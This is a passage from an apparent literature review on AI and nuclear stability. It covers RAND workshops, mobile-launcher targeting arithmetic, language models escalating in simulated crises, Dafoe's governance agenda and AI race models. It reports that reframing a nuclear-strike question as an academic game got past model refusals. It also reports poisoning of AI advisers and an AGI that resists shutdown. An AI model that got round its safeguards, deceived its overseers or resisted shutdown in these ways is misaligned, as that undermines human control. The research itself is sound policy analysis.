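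On 9 June, 15 people met at RAND's office in Arlington, Virginia, among them officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Eight worked on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly on policy, and the other two knew how the armed forces buy equipment. RAND asked them what they would do about the problems raised at the earlier workshops. To protect American missiles from an enemy's tracking system, they would attack the system's sensors and communications rather than its AI. They saw many weaknesses in the American programme to modernise nuclear forces, but no obviously better alternative. Most also doubted that arms control for AI was possible or desirable, and many thought it would require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers.

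Workshops like these are good at bringing out arguments. A nuclear planner who has never heard of adversarial manipulation can learn in an afternoon why a tracking system might fail, and an AI researcher can learn why a partial success might be dangerous. But such workshops are poor evidence of how likely any outcome is. Geist and Lohn kept the participants anonymous and did not report how many held each opinion, so readers cannot judge how much weight a particular view deserves. They reported that participants agreed that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability but disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession.

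### Possible futures and the three camps

The participants described four main ways AI might develop. Progress might level off once current methods matured. It might continue in small steps, each unremarkable but adding up to something astonishing by 2040. There might be a "limited breakout", in which a program rapidly improved itself to the limits of its hardware but remained worse than people in some respects. Or AI might become superintelligent. Geist and Lohn thought it was difficult to argue rigorously for any of these over the others. When considering nuclear war, they treated small steps and a limited breakout as the same case, because both would lead to very capable AI that could still make mistakes.

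They also sorted opinions about nuclear security into three camps. *Complacents* thought that the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. They believed a computer could judge escalation better than people only if it was better than people at nearly everything. *Alarmists* thought that AI would endanger existing forces, or that nobody should trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. Some of them had worked on earlier attempts to write such algorithms, and the results had made them uneasy. *Subversionists* worried most that an enemy could trick the AI. The two authors combined the camps with the possible futures roughly as follows.

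| Camp | AI stagnates | AI advances but remains fallible | AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | Even advanced AI will lack the data and find the problems too complex | Unlikely, but it would probably be safer than people |
| Alarmists | Unlikely | Algorithms that barely work will alarm rivals and may fail in use | Inevitable in the end, and likely to destroy humanity on purpose or by accident |
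| Subversionists | No particular view | An enemy could make AI fail disastrously, or the ability to make it fail could be reassuring | It would resist both trickery and human control |

The Subversionists' position in the middle column has two sides because deception can protect weapons or help someone attack them. A country that can fool its rival's tracking system may feel safe again, while one that believes it can fool its rival's warning system may think it can strike first without retaliation.

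Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented. This weakens any conclusion about what experts generally believed in 2017. It matters less for the paper's main argument, which is about what would happen if AI were good enough to frighten a rival. A Complacent could accept that argument and still think the fear was mistaken. So far, the Complacents' expectation that AI would stagnate looks wrong.

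### Hitting a mobile missile launcher

An attacker who wants to destroy a mobile launcher has to find it and then hit it before it moves too far. AI could help a great deal with the search, by recognising launchers in images and combining the images with other intelligence, but the launcher can keep driving while the weapon is on its way. The RAND model, built by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, accounted for both problems by including the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of different weapons, and the distance at which each could destroy a launcher.

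Even an attacker who knew exactly where the launcher was at the moment of firing would need three W88 warheads to cover it, or five of the smaller W76s, if a Trident missile from a submarine took ten minutes to arrive. A W88 has an explosive power of 475 kilotons and a W76 of 100 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same with one or two warheads. If the flight lasted only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

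Simple arithmetic, which is not part of the RAND model, shows why flight time matters so much. Suppose a launcher can drive in any direction at a speed *v* of 30 kilometres an hour. After a time *t*, it must be somewhere inside a circle of radius *vt*, which has an area of π(*vt*)².

| Time since the last known position | Farthest the launcher can have gone | Area to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 km | about 3 km² |
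| 10 minutes | 5 km | about 79 km² |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | about 707 km² |

The area grows with the square of the time, so a flight five times as long leaves 25 times as much ground to cover. Real launchers have to avoid obstacles and often keep to roads, so the true area is smaller and less regular. Conventional weapons become useful only at short range for the same reason. If the flight takes a tenth of the time, a weapon with a tenth of the destructive radius can do the same job.

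The clock restarts whenever the weapon receives a new position for the launcher. AI that tracked the launcher throughout the flight could therefore reduce the number of warheads needed, but the weapon would also have to steer itself very precisely at the end. Geist and Lohn thought that AI might overcome some of the limits in the model fairly soon, but was less likely to overcome others by 2040. An attacker would still have to place its weapons very close to the launchers, and the opportunity to strike might last only minutes.

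Conventional weapons make this more dangerous, because a threat to use them is much easier to believe than a threat of nuclear attack. If a rival moved such weapons to a country's borders during a crisis, the country's leaders might conclude that they had to launch their missiles before they lost them. The two researchers suggested that countries could agree not to base weapons capable of striking mobile launchers within a certain distance of them. Inspectors could check where aircraft and missiles were without examining any software, which avoids much of the monitoring problem that Allen and Chan had identified.

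Disarming a country is also much harder than destroying one launcher. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, about five will survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is less than 1 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, that chance is only 37 percent. These figures are again illustrative and assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A surviving missile can destroy a city, so an attacker who knew these odds would have good reason to hold back.

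But the defender does not know the attacker's odds. It may have seen reports of impressive new sensors and must decide whether to rely on missiles that might no longer be hidden. It can build more missiles, keep them ready to fire at short notice, or plan to launch them as soon as its warning system reports an attack. Each option protects its ability to retaliate but makes an accident or an arms race more likely. Geist and Lohn therefore argued that AI might be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty", and that a capability that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that already works.

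They thought that Russia was already reacting in this way. Around 2000, it planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later lost confidence that the mobile missiles would survive and invested in the Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile with several warheads. A silo is an easy target, so Russia would be under pressure to fire the Sarmat before enemy warheads arrived, leaving very little time to check whether a warning was false.

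The model's numbers are less certain than this reasoning. RAND did not publish the underlying research, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions, such as how fast a launcher could move. The model also covers only launchers on land. Finding submarines is a different problem, and a country with missiles at sea could still retaliate after losing every land-based launcher.

### AI as an adviser

Geist and Lohn's other case was an AI that advises leaders in a crisis. They thought the United States was unlikely to give a computer direct control over its launchers, and several governments have since publicly committed to keeping people in control. But an adviser can influence a decision without any connection to the weapons. AlphaGo had mastered Go, and its makers were working on StarCraft, a computer game with armies, supplies and hidden information. Geist and Lohn reasoned from these games that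 by 2040 an AI might play parts of military war games better than any person. Commanders would then probably trust its suggestions at least as much as their staff's.

Some workshop participants were sure that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine it, and the split seemed to be generational. People who rely on AI every day to choose a route or answer a message may come to trust it in situations where it is unproven.

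Nuclear war differs from everyday tasks in two important ways. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so an AI has no real examples to learn from, although human leaders have the same problem. A country planning an attack would also gain a lot from misleading its rival's AI adviser, whereas nobody gains by making a navigation system send its users the wrong way. The country might hack the system or corrupt its training data, perhaps by behaving for years in ways that set a false precedent. Or it might do what researchers did with the picture of a panda, and arrange its troop movements and public statements in a pattern that the AI would misread. An enemy who believed the AI would classify a particular pattern of missile launches as harmless might risk a first strike.

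The danger with tracking systems is therefore mainly that a rival overestimates them, while with advisers it is mainly that their own users do. Thorough testing would help with advisers, but testers can only try the attacks they can think of.

Geist and Lohn also described ways AI could make war less likely. A good AI adviser could catch human errors, and better warning systems could prevent false alarms like the one in 1983. They considered sharing the adviser's algorithm with the enemy, so that both sides would know what would provoke a response. The enemy could then go right up to the limit but would be less likely to cross it by mistake. The participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its faults. Later, the systems might make fewer mistakes than people.

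### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces began to experiment with AI advisers much earlier than 2040. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that in July 2023 the American Defense Department was testing five large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as planners in a simulated conflict. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and can discuss almost any subject, so researchers no longer have to extrapolate from AI that plays Go and StarCraft. They can present a model with an invented crisis and see which actions it selects.

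Rivera and colleagues created eight imaginary nations, loosely based on real ones, and had one language model play all eight. They ran the games with five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model then described the consequences. The games started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and the researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

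All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. They tended to build up their forces in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some produced justifications based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that their prompts probably influenced the results, so the experiment does not show how a model would behave in a real government.

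*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

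The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. The taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them, although full-scale strategic attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in. Even when losing badly, the models never accommodated an opponent or withdrew, and at most reduced the level of violence.

Payne also found that deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games against the other two models without a deadline, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 percent with one. These percentages rest on only 12 games per model, so they are weak evidence about which model is the better strategist. They are more useful as a warning that an adviser that seemed passive in an exercise without time pressure might recommend something very different in a real crisis, when leaders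 have minutes to decide.

Small changes in how someone asks the question can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* describes a test of nine models in a contest between two countries over an imaginary resource called "oranium". Only one country has nuclear weapons, so it can destroy the other without fear of retaliation. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds and let the model decide the tenth, changing only the language. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore weak protection if a user can get an answer by describing the decision differently.

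None of these experiments involved a real adviser to a real leader. A model that plays a president in a game may be trying to win, and it might give more cautious advice to an official who asked for options. People might also escalate in the same position, so the models' behaviour has to be compared with that of humans. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made this comparison by giving language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. These results support the Alarmists' reluctance to trust algorithms and the Subversionists' concern about manipulated inputs.

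### Why the study set superintelligence aside

Geist and Lohn concentrated on capable but fallible AI, and briefly explained why they left superintelligence out. Following Bostrom, they wrote that a superintelligence would either be benevolent and solve humanity's problems, including the danger of nuclear war, or destroy humanity, deliberately or incidentally, with nuclear weapons being only one of many ways to do it. In either case the role of nuclear security would be "trivial". They added that most AI experts did not seem to think superintelligence imminent or inevitable.

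The argument has some force, because knowing how many warheads it takes to destroy a launcher would be of little use once a machine could outwit every government. But it applies only after superintelligence exists, and governments would have to live through the period before that. If one country's laboratories seemed to be a year away from a machine that could find every submarine or disable every missile, its rivals might believe that their nuclear weapons would protect them for only one more year. They could threaten war, sabotage the laboratories or attack. Nuclear security would therefore be very important during that year, even if the machine never worked.

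This objection uses the RAND paper's own reasoning about launchers, which was that a tracking system can make a rival desperate just by looking effective. The same should be true of a project to build superintelligence. The two researchers may have overlooked this because they took from Bostrom the idea that an intelligence explosion could last only hours or minutes, leaving rivals no time to react. But rivals could react to the years of progress beforehand, and many people who expect superintelligence also expect it to arrive more slowly.

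The choice between a benevolent and a destructive superintelligence also leaves out one that obeys its owners. If one government controlled such a machine, other countries might fear it as much as they would fear a hostile machine, and they would have to decide whether their nuclear weapons could still deter that government.

The study rates as "accepting" on the scale used here. Geist and Lohn included superintelligence among the possible futures of AI and in their table of opinions. But they were more hesitant than Allen and Chan, and noted that experts disagreed about whether it was plausible. They described its effects too briefly to count as analysis, and based no recommendation on it.

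### RAND's later work on AGI

In December 2023 RAND started a programme on the geopolitics of AGI, taking up the question that the 2018 paper passed over. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, explain that the programme's researchers disagree about when and how AGI might arrive but accept AI that exceeds human abilities as a technically credible possibility. If they dismissed that possibility and were wrong, they would have nothing useful to offer when AGI arrived, which is a reason to prepare even if AGI is unlikely.

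RAND's exercises also changed. The first workshop in 2017 started with conflicts between countries, and participants considered where AI might fit in. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a newer series called "Day After AGI", which starts with a crisis caused by advanced AI. Participants advise a simulated national security adviser on what governments should do.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, act beyond human control, or make countries less secure while they raced to build it. On the last problem, he said that what governments believed about a rival's progress could matter as much as the technology itself, which extends the launcher argument to AGI. He also described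 an AGI that resists attempts to switch it off, whereas the 2018 paper did not explain how a loss of control might happen.

The period before AGI is also a central subject of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which countries cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She therefore suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because racing encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

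In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would free a country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. He argues that it could not predict a decision that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, or rehearse a full attack on another country's nuclear forces in the real world. If it built a perfect missile defence, enemies could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country instead. Fearon says he broadly agrees with Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which also doubts that AI would make a disarming first strike possible. Their position is a better reason to be calm about superintelligence than the 2018 paper's, because it covers the period before superintelligence and a machine that obeys one government. It is less reassuring about machines that act on their own, a problem on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

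RAND also examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because people are too widely scattered and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

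This result corrects the 2018 paper, which had listed nuclear strikes among the possible methods of extinction. But the team did not rule out extinction by other means. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, although the AI would still have to reach isolated communities. A few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. In every case, the AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it or hide what it was doing, and keep running after society had collapsed. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all these abilities, perhaps by accident. His team studied only three known dangers, not weapons that a superintelligence might invent.

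The most direct proposal for the period before superintelligence came from outside RAND. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain it as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. If any country made an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter countries from trying.

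Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack, MAIM threatens a country while it is still developing AI. Rivals would therefore have to judge how close a project was to success, and might sabotage one that posed no danger. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply on RAND's AGI newsletter, calls the idea compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. RAND has also published an "AGI Rideout" strategy that puts resilience first, which would mean making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could withstand a rival's advances without having to stop them.

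How urgent these measures are depends partly on how likely such an attack is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the race for AGI might lead to preventive war and judged the probability low. They found war relatively more likely when a country that already had AGI tried to keep others from getting it than when rivals tried to stop another country from getting it first. MAIM is designed mainly to prevent a monopoly, so it may address the less likely of these two wars.

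## Theory and open questions: the Oxford research agenda of 2018

Geist and Lohn had set superintelligence aside because they thought it would make nuclear security irrelevant. Four months after their paper, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, published a research agenda that covered superintelligence. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out the questions he thought researchers should answer before very capable AI arrived. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and Oxford who later joined Google DeepMind. He relied on argument and the existing literature, not new data, and much of the 53-page agenda consists of questions.

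Dafoe defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. It complements AI safety, which deals with the technical side. A safety researcher might look for a way to build a system that accepts correction, while a governance researcher would ask whether the company building the system has the time and incentive to use that method.

### The agenda's three parts

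Dafoe explained how he divided the field by comparing it to building a city. The *technical landscape* corresponds to knowing what the materials cost and what they can bear. *AI politics* corresponds to handling the conflicting interests of developers, residents and businesses. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan for the city people would build if they could cooperate.

Research on the technical landscape covers which capabilities might appear, in what order and with how much warning. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, data and talent, and to make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Failed forecasts, he wrote, would at least give the field hard evidence of its ignorance.

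The agenda's questions about AI politics range from unemployment to war. One is whether autonomous weapons would remove a historical check on dictators by letting them repress the population without the consent of army officers. Another is what might suddenly change public opinion. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was not a significant development, but public alarm changed American technology policy within months.

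Dafoe admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part of the agenda. He saw a conflict there between security and autonomy. Preventing anyone from building a catastrophic system might require close surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down, but a body with that power could become tyrannical.

### Transformative AI and four catastrophic risks

Dafoe defined *transformative AI* as advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He reserved "revolutionary" for effects as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so his threshold for "transformative" was lower. He wanted the field to learn from people who studied smaller changes, and he noted that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He acknowledged that a broad definition might distract researchers from the largest effects.

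He listed four sources of catastrophic risk:

- *Robust totalitarianism.* Lie detection, cheap sensors and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to its rulers, and make a dictatorship very hard to remove.
- *War between great powers.* AI could tempt a country to attack before a rival became too strong, or make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage.
- *Superhuman AI with the wrong goals.* Such a system could cause human extinction. Dafoe thought this much more likely if companies or countries were racing, because safety work takes time.
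- *Value erosion from competition.* Even without a disaster, everyone might have to keep giving up things they care about in order to keep up with their rivals.

Only the danger of superhuman AI with the wrong goals requires machines that surpass people in every area. A government could build a surveillance state with narrow systems. Dafoe cited the RAND paper for the danger that AI might cause nuclear war without any accident or misuse. He called such dangers *systemic risks* because they come from competition among many actors, and he thought researchers had neglected them in favour of accidents with a single system.

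### Superintelligence in the agenda

Dafoe expected superintelligence to change the world more than the industrial revolution had. Unlike the Belfer and RAND studies, his agenda covers several ways AI might improve very quickly, including recursive improvement and an "overhang", a stock of something useful that a single discovery suddenly makes available. For instance, if the world had far more processors than existing programs could use well, a better algorithm could run on all of them at once. His example of a data overhang was the text of digitised textbooks and the internet, which would become available to AI once a machine could read it. Language models have since learned mainly from this kind of material, although they improved over years rather than in one jump.

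He also gave the sceptics' reasons for expecting no such jump. Technical progress is usually gradual and uneven, and AI in 2018 was far better than people at some games and far worse at others. If this continued, some transformative capabilities would arrive long before the rest, and governments would face a series of separate problems.

Dafoe mostly adopted Bostrom's arguments about what a superintelligence would do, but he added a comparison with companies. Volkswagen deceived regulators about its cars' emissions, even though its employees had common sense and were about as intelligent as the regulators. A powerful AI might lack common sense and be much more intelligent than the institutions overseeing it.

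How much government action this calls for depends on the cost of safety. Dafoe described several views:

| View | Cost of making advanced AI safe, compared with the cost of developing it |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 10 percent |
| Medium | 10 to 100 percent |
| Hard or nearly impossible | More than 100 percent, like building a moon rocket without a single test launch |

He did not choose between them. Ordinary regulation and the fear of lawsuits may be enough if safety requires little sacrifice, but governments may need radically new institutions if it requires a lot and a small lead over competitors is very valuable.

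The agenda belongs at "recommending" on this report's scale. Dafoe analysed how superintelligence might arise and why its operators might fail to control it. Because of that danger, he advised researchers to begin designing international agreements at once, since rivals might cooperate if they came to see racing as a threat to human existence. The best argument for a lower rating is that his advice is mostly calls for research, many of which would be justified by concerns about surveillance or nuclear stability alone. The Belfer study also recommended research, but its long-term questions were about AGI.

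### Questions about racing, verification and control

In a technology race, Dafoe wrote, the competitors gain a lot from being ahead of each other, so they are tempted to sacrifice safety and openness for speed. His questions about such races and how to end them include the following:

- Are races more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and does this hold in general?
- Could a leading team keep its lead by closing off its research?
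- Could inspectors check a machine's objectives without learning the technical secrets behind its capabilities?
- Would the great powers ever give up enough authority to a global inspection agency or governing body?

For the last of these, Dafoe described four possible institutions of increasing strength. The weakest would only set safety standards, and he considered it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger one would also rule on violations and authorise countries to impose sanctions, and a still stronger one could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would own and run the dangerous technology, like the international authority that the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

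Dafoe also suggested that countries would be most likely to cooperate when they agree on what compliance means, can check it quickly, and would not lose much if a rival cheated. He thought AI met all of these conditions poorly, but that fear of a common catastrophe might compensate. He also thought the fairly cooperative relationship between China and the West made cooperation on AI more likely, but that relationship has since become much worse.

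An agenda like this can show how questions in different fields depend on each other. For example, whether two governments can trust a treaty depends partly on whether outsiders can tell that an AI system is safe, which is a question for computer scientists. A diplomat might not think to ask them, and they might not know that anyone needed the answer.

The agenda cannot show how likely any of these events are. Dafoe wrote in the preface that his focus on extreme risks did not mean he thought them probable. His figures came from a survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave about a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within a decade and about 25 percent within two. He warned that these researchers had no known skill at forecasting. A list of questions is also hard to prove wrong, though a question may rest on a false assumption, as when someone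 asks how to end a race and so assumes that there will be one.

### A model of an AI race

Dafoe's claim that racing makes AI more dangerous relied on *Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper from the same institute (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

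A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Armstrong and colleagues found that the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. They gave the reason only briefly, but the steps are simple:

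1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − Δ.
2. The follower's AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so this is what winning is worth to it.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader succeeds, so losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The follower will therefore cut its safety to win if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.

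With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, it can maintain 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent. If the leader tried 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while losing would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower would take the risk. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

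In this model, then, a small lead is more dangerous than a large one. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. The following figures come from putting µ = 2 into their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
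|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team without this knowledge has little reason to think that cutting safety slightly will change who wins, but it knows that the cut would make its own AI more dangerous. If it learns that a rival is almost level, it can see that a small cut may decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues therefore thought that secrecy could sometimes help, although it would also make trust harder to build.

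#### The assumptions behind the result

The model assumes there is one prize and that safety always slows a team down. If safety work also made AI more useful, as it might for a customer who needs reliable software, the leader would sacrifice less by being safe. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level once, knows exactly how dangerous that level is, and faces no regulator.

The model's results depend heavily on how bad a disaster is compared with losing the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, and so assumes that the disaster affects them all equally. If the disaster would kill the members of every team, few teams should consider a rival's success just as bad. Their enmity might then be 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. The most alarming figures therefore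 describe extraordinarily hostile teams. Real teams might still race with much less enmity if they underestimated the danger, a mistake the model does not allow for.

*To regulate or not* (2019) also models an AI race, but it assumes the risk falls only on participants who ignore safety. That assumption might suit a company whose faulty product ruins its own business, but not an AI that nobody can control. The Oxford model fits a shared catastrophe better, and it shows that teams who all want to avoid disaster can still make one likely. Nobody has measured Δ or *e* for an actual company, so the 70 percent is not an estimate for any real race.

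### What newer work says about races

Dafoe asked which conclusions about races would hold up under different assumptions. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), replaces the single choice of the 2013 model with a race that develops over time. Two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and the leader's progress may destroy both. Once the danger is large compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and follow. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably reckless, both may race until disaster is certain.

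*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, restraint can be a stable outcome but racing cannot. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but does not always rule out a race. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that can conceal new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

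This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result about information. In the older model, a team can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to work out how much safety it must give up, because nobody can respond later. When firms can respond, they can use it to reward restraint and catch cheating. The assumption that firms can respond is more realistic, because AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely. The advice to prefer secrecy therefore looks weak for a long race, though it might still apply to a final sprint.

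Other researchers disagree about how much the prospect of catastrophe would deter racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe. This is possible if each player expects a rival to go ahead anyway, since waiting would then not save the player who waits. By contrast, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues from national self-interest, and finds severe problems with racing even if one accepts much of its supporters' worldview.

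These papers give only a conditional answer to Dafoe's question about when races are dangerous. Rational competitors may race or hold back, depending on the risk, what they can see and what they expect of each other. Company leaders' statements suggest that they see a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In September, Fudenberg and Koh report, Amodei publicly called for slowing the development of capabilities, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

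### What newer work says about verification

Researchers have made more practical progress on Dafoe's questions about verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines several ways to check compliance with each of several possible rules, and how feasible they are. Ideally, countries might allow an AI project only after experts had approved a detailed case that it was safe. The report describes this as too difficult to discuss properly while AI safety is so poorly understood, and mostly uses limits on the computing power used in training instead. Inspectors can count processors more easily than they can assess an AI system's goals, but a system that meets the limit may still be unsafe.

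*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of verification, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another. It discusses how to find hidden backdoors in large numbers of chips, how to account for the computing a data centre has done, and how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Dafoe had asked whether verification was possible at all, and researchers can now argue about particular methods. Those methods would still have to be turned into an inspection system that rival armies trust. Neither report settles whether the great powers would accept a strong international authority, which depends more on their governments than on technology.

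### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

Six months before the agenda, Dafoe and 25 co-authors had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The report had a much shorter horizon, considering only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and Dafoe's co-authors included Gregory Allen of the Belfer study, Paul Scharre of CNAS and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

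Brundage and colleagues examined deliberate harm to digital, physical and political security. With AI, a criminal could write convincing fraudulent messages to thousands of people, a terrorist could direct a swarm of small drones, and a government could spread propaganda tailored to each reader. In each case, AI makes the attack cheaper or lets more people carry it out. They advised AI researchers to think about misuse before publishing their work and to borrow methods from computer security, such as having experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

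They explicitly left out both a "race to the bottom" on safety and conflicts that fast autonomous weapons might push out of control. They called these threats real and urgent, but the report covered only intentional harm. *Racing to the Precipice* and the RAND paper therefore deal with threats that the report excluded.

The short horizon meant that people who disagreed about superintelligence could still agree that forged audio was a problem, and that readers could check the forecasts within a few years. Automated hacking grew as expected, although the attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025 came after the five-year period. A five-year limit would also have left out any danger that was ten years away but needed ten years of preparation.

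Brundage and colleagues returned briefly to the longer term in their conclusion. They wrote that highly capable systems might one day let anyone, including hackers, "just add your own goals", and that preparation should begin before this was possible. They also cited a survey in which nearly all the AI researchers expected machines to eventually outperform people at every task it covered. The report qualifies as "accepting" on the scale used here because it treats such machines as a real possibility, but only barely, since it places most of their consequences outside its scope.

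### Long-term risks and present harms

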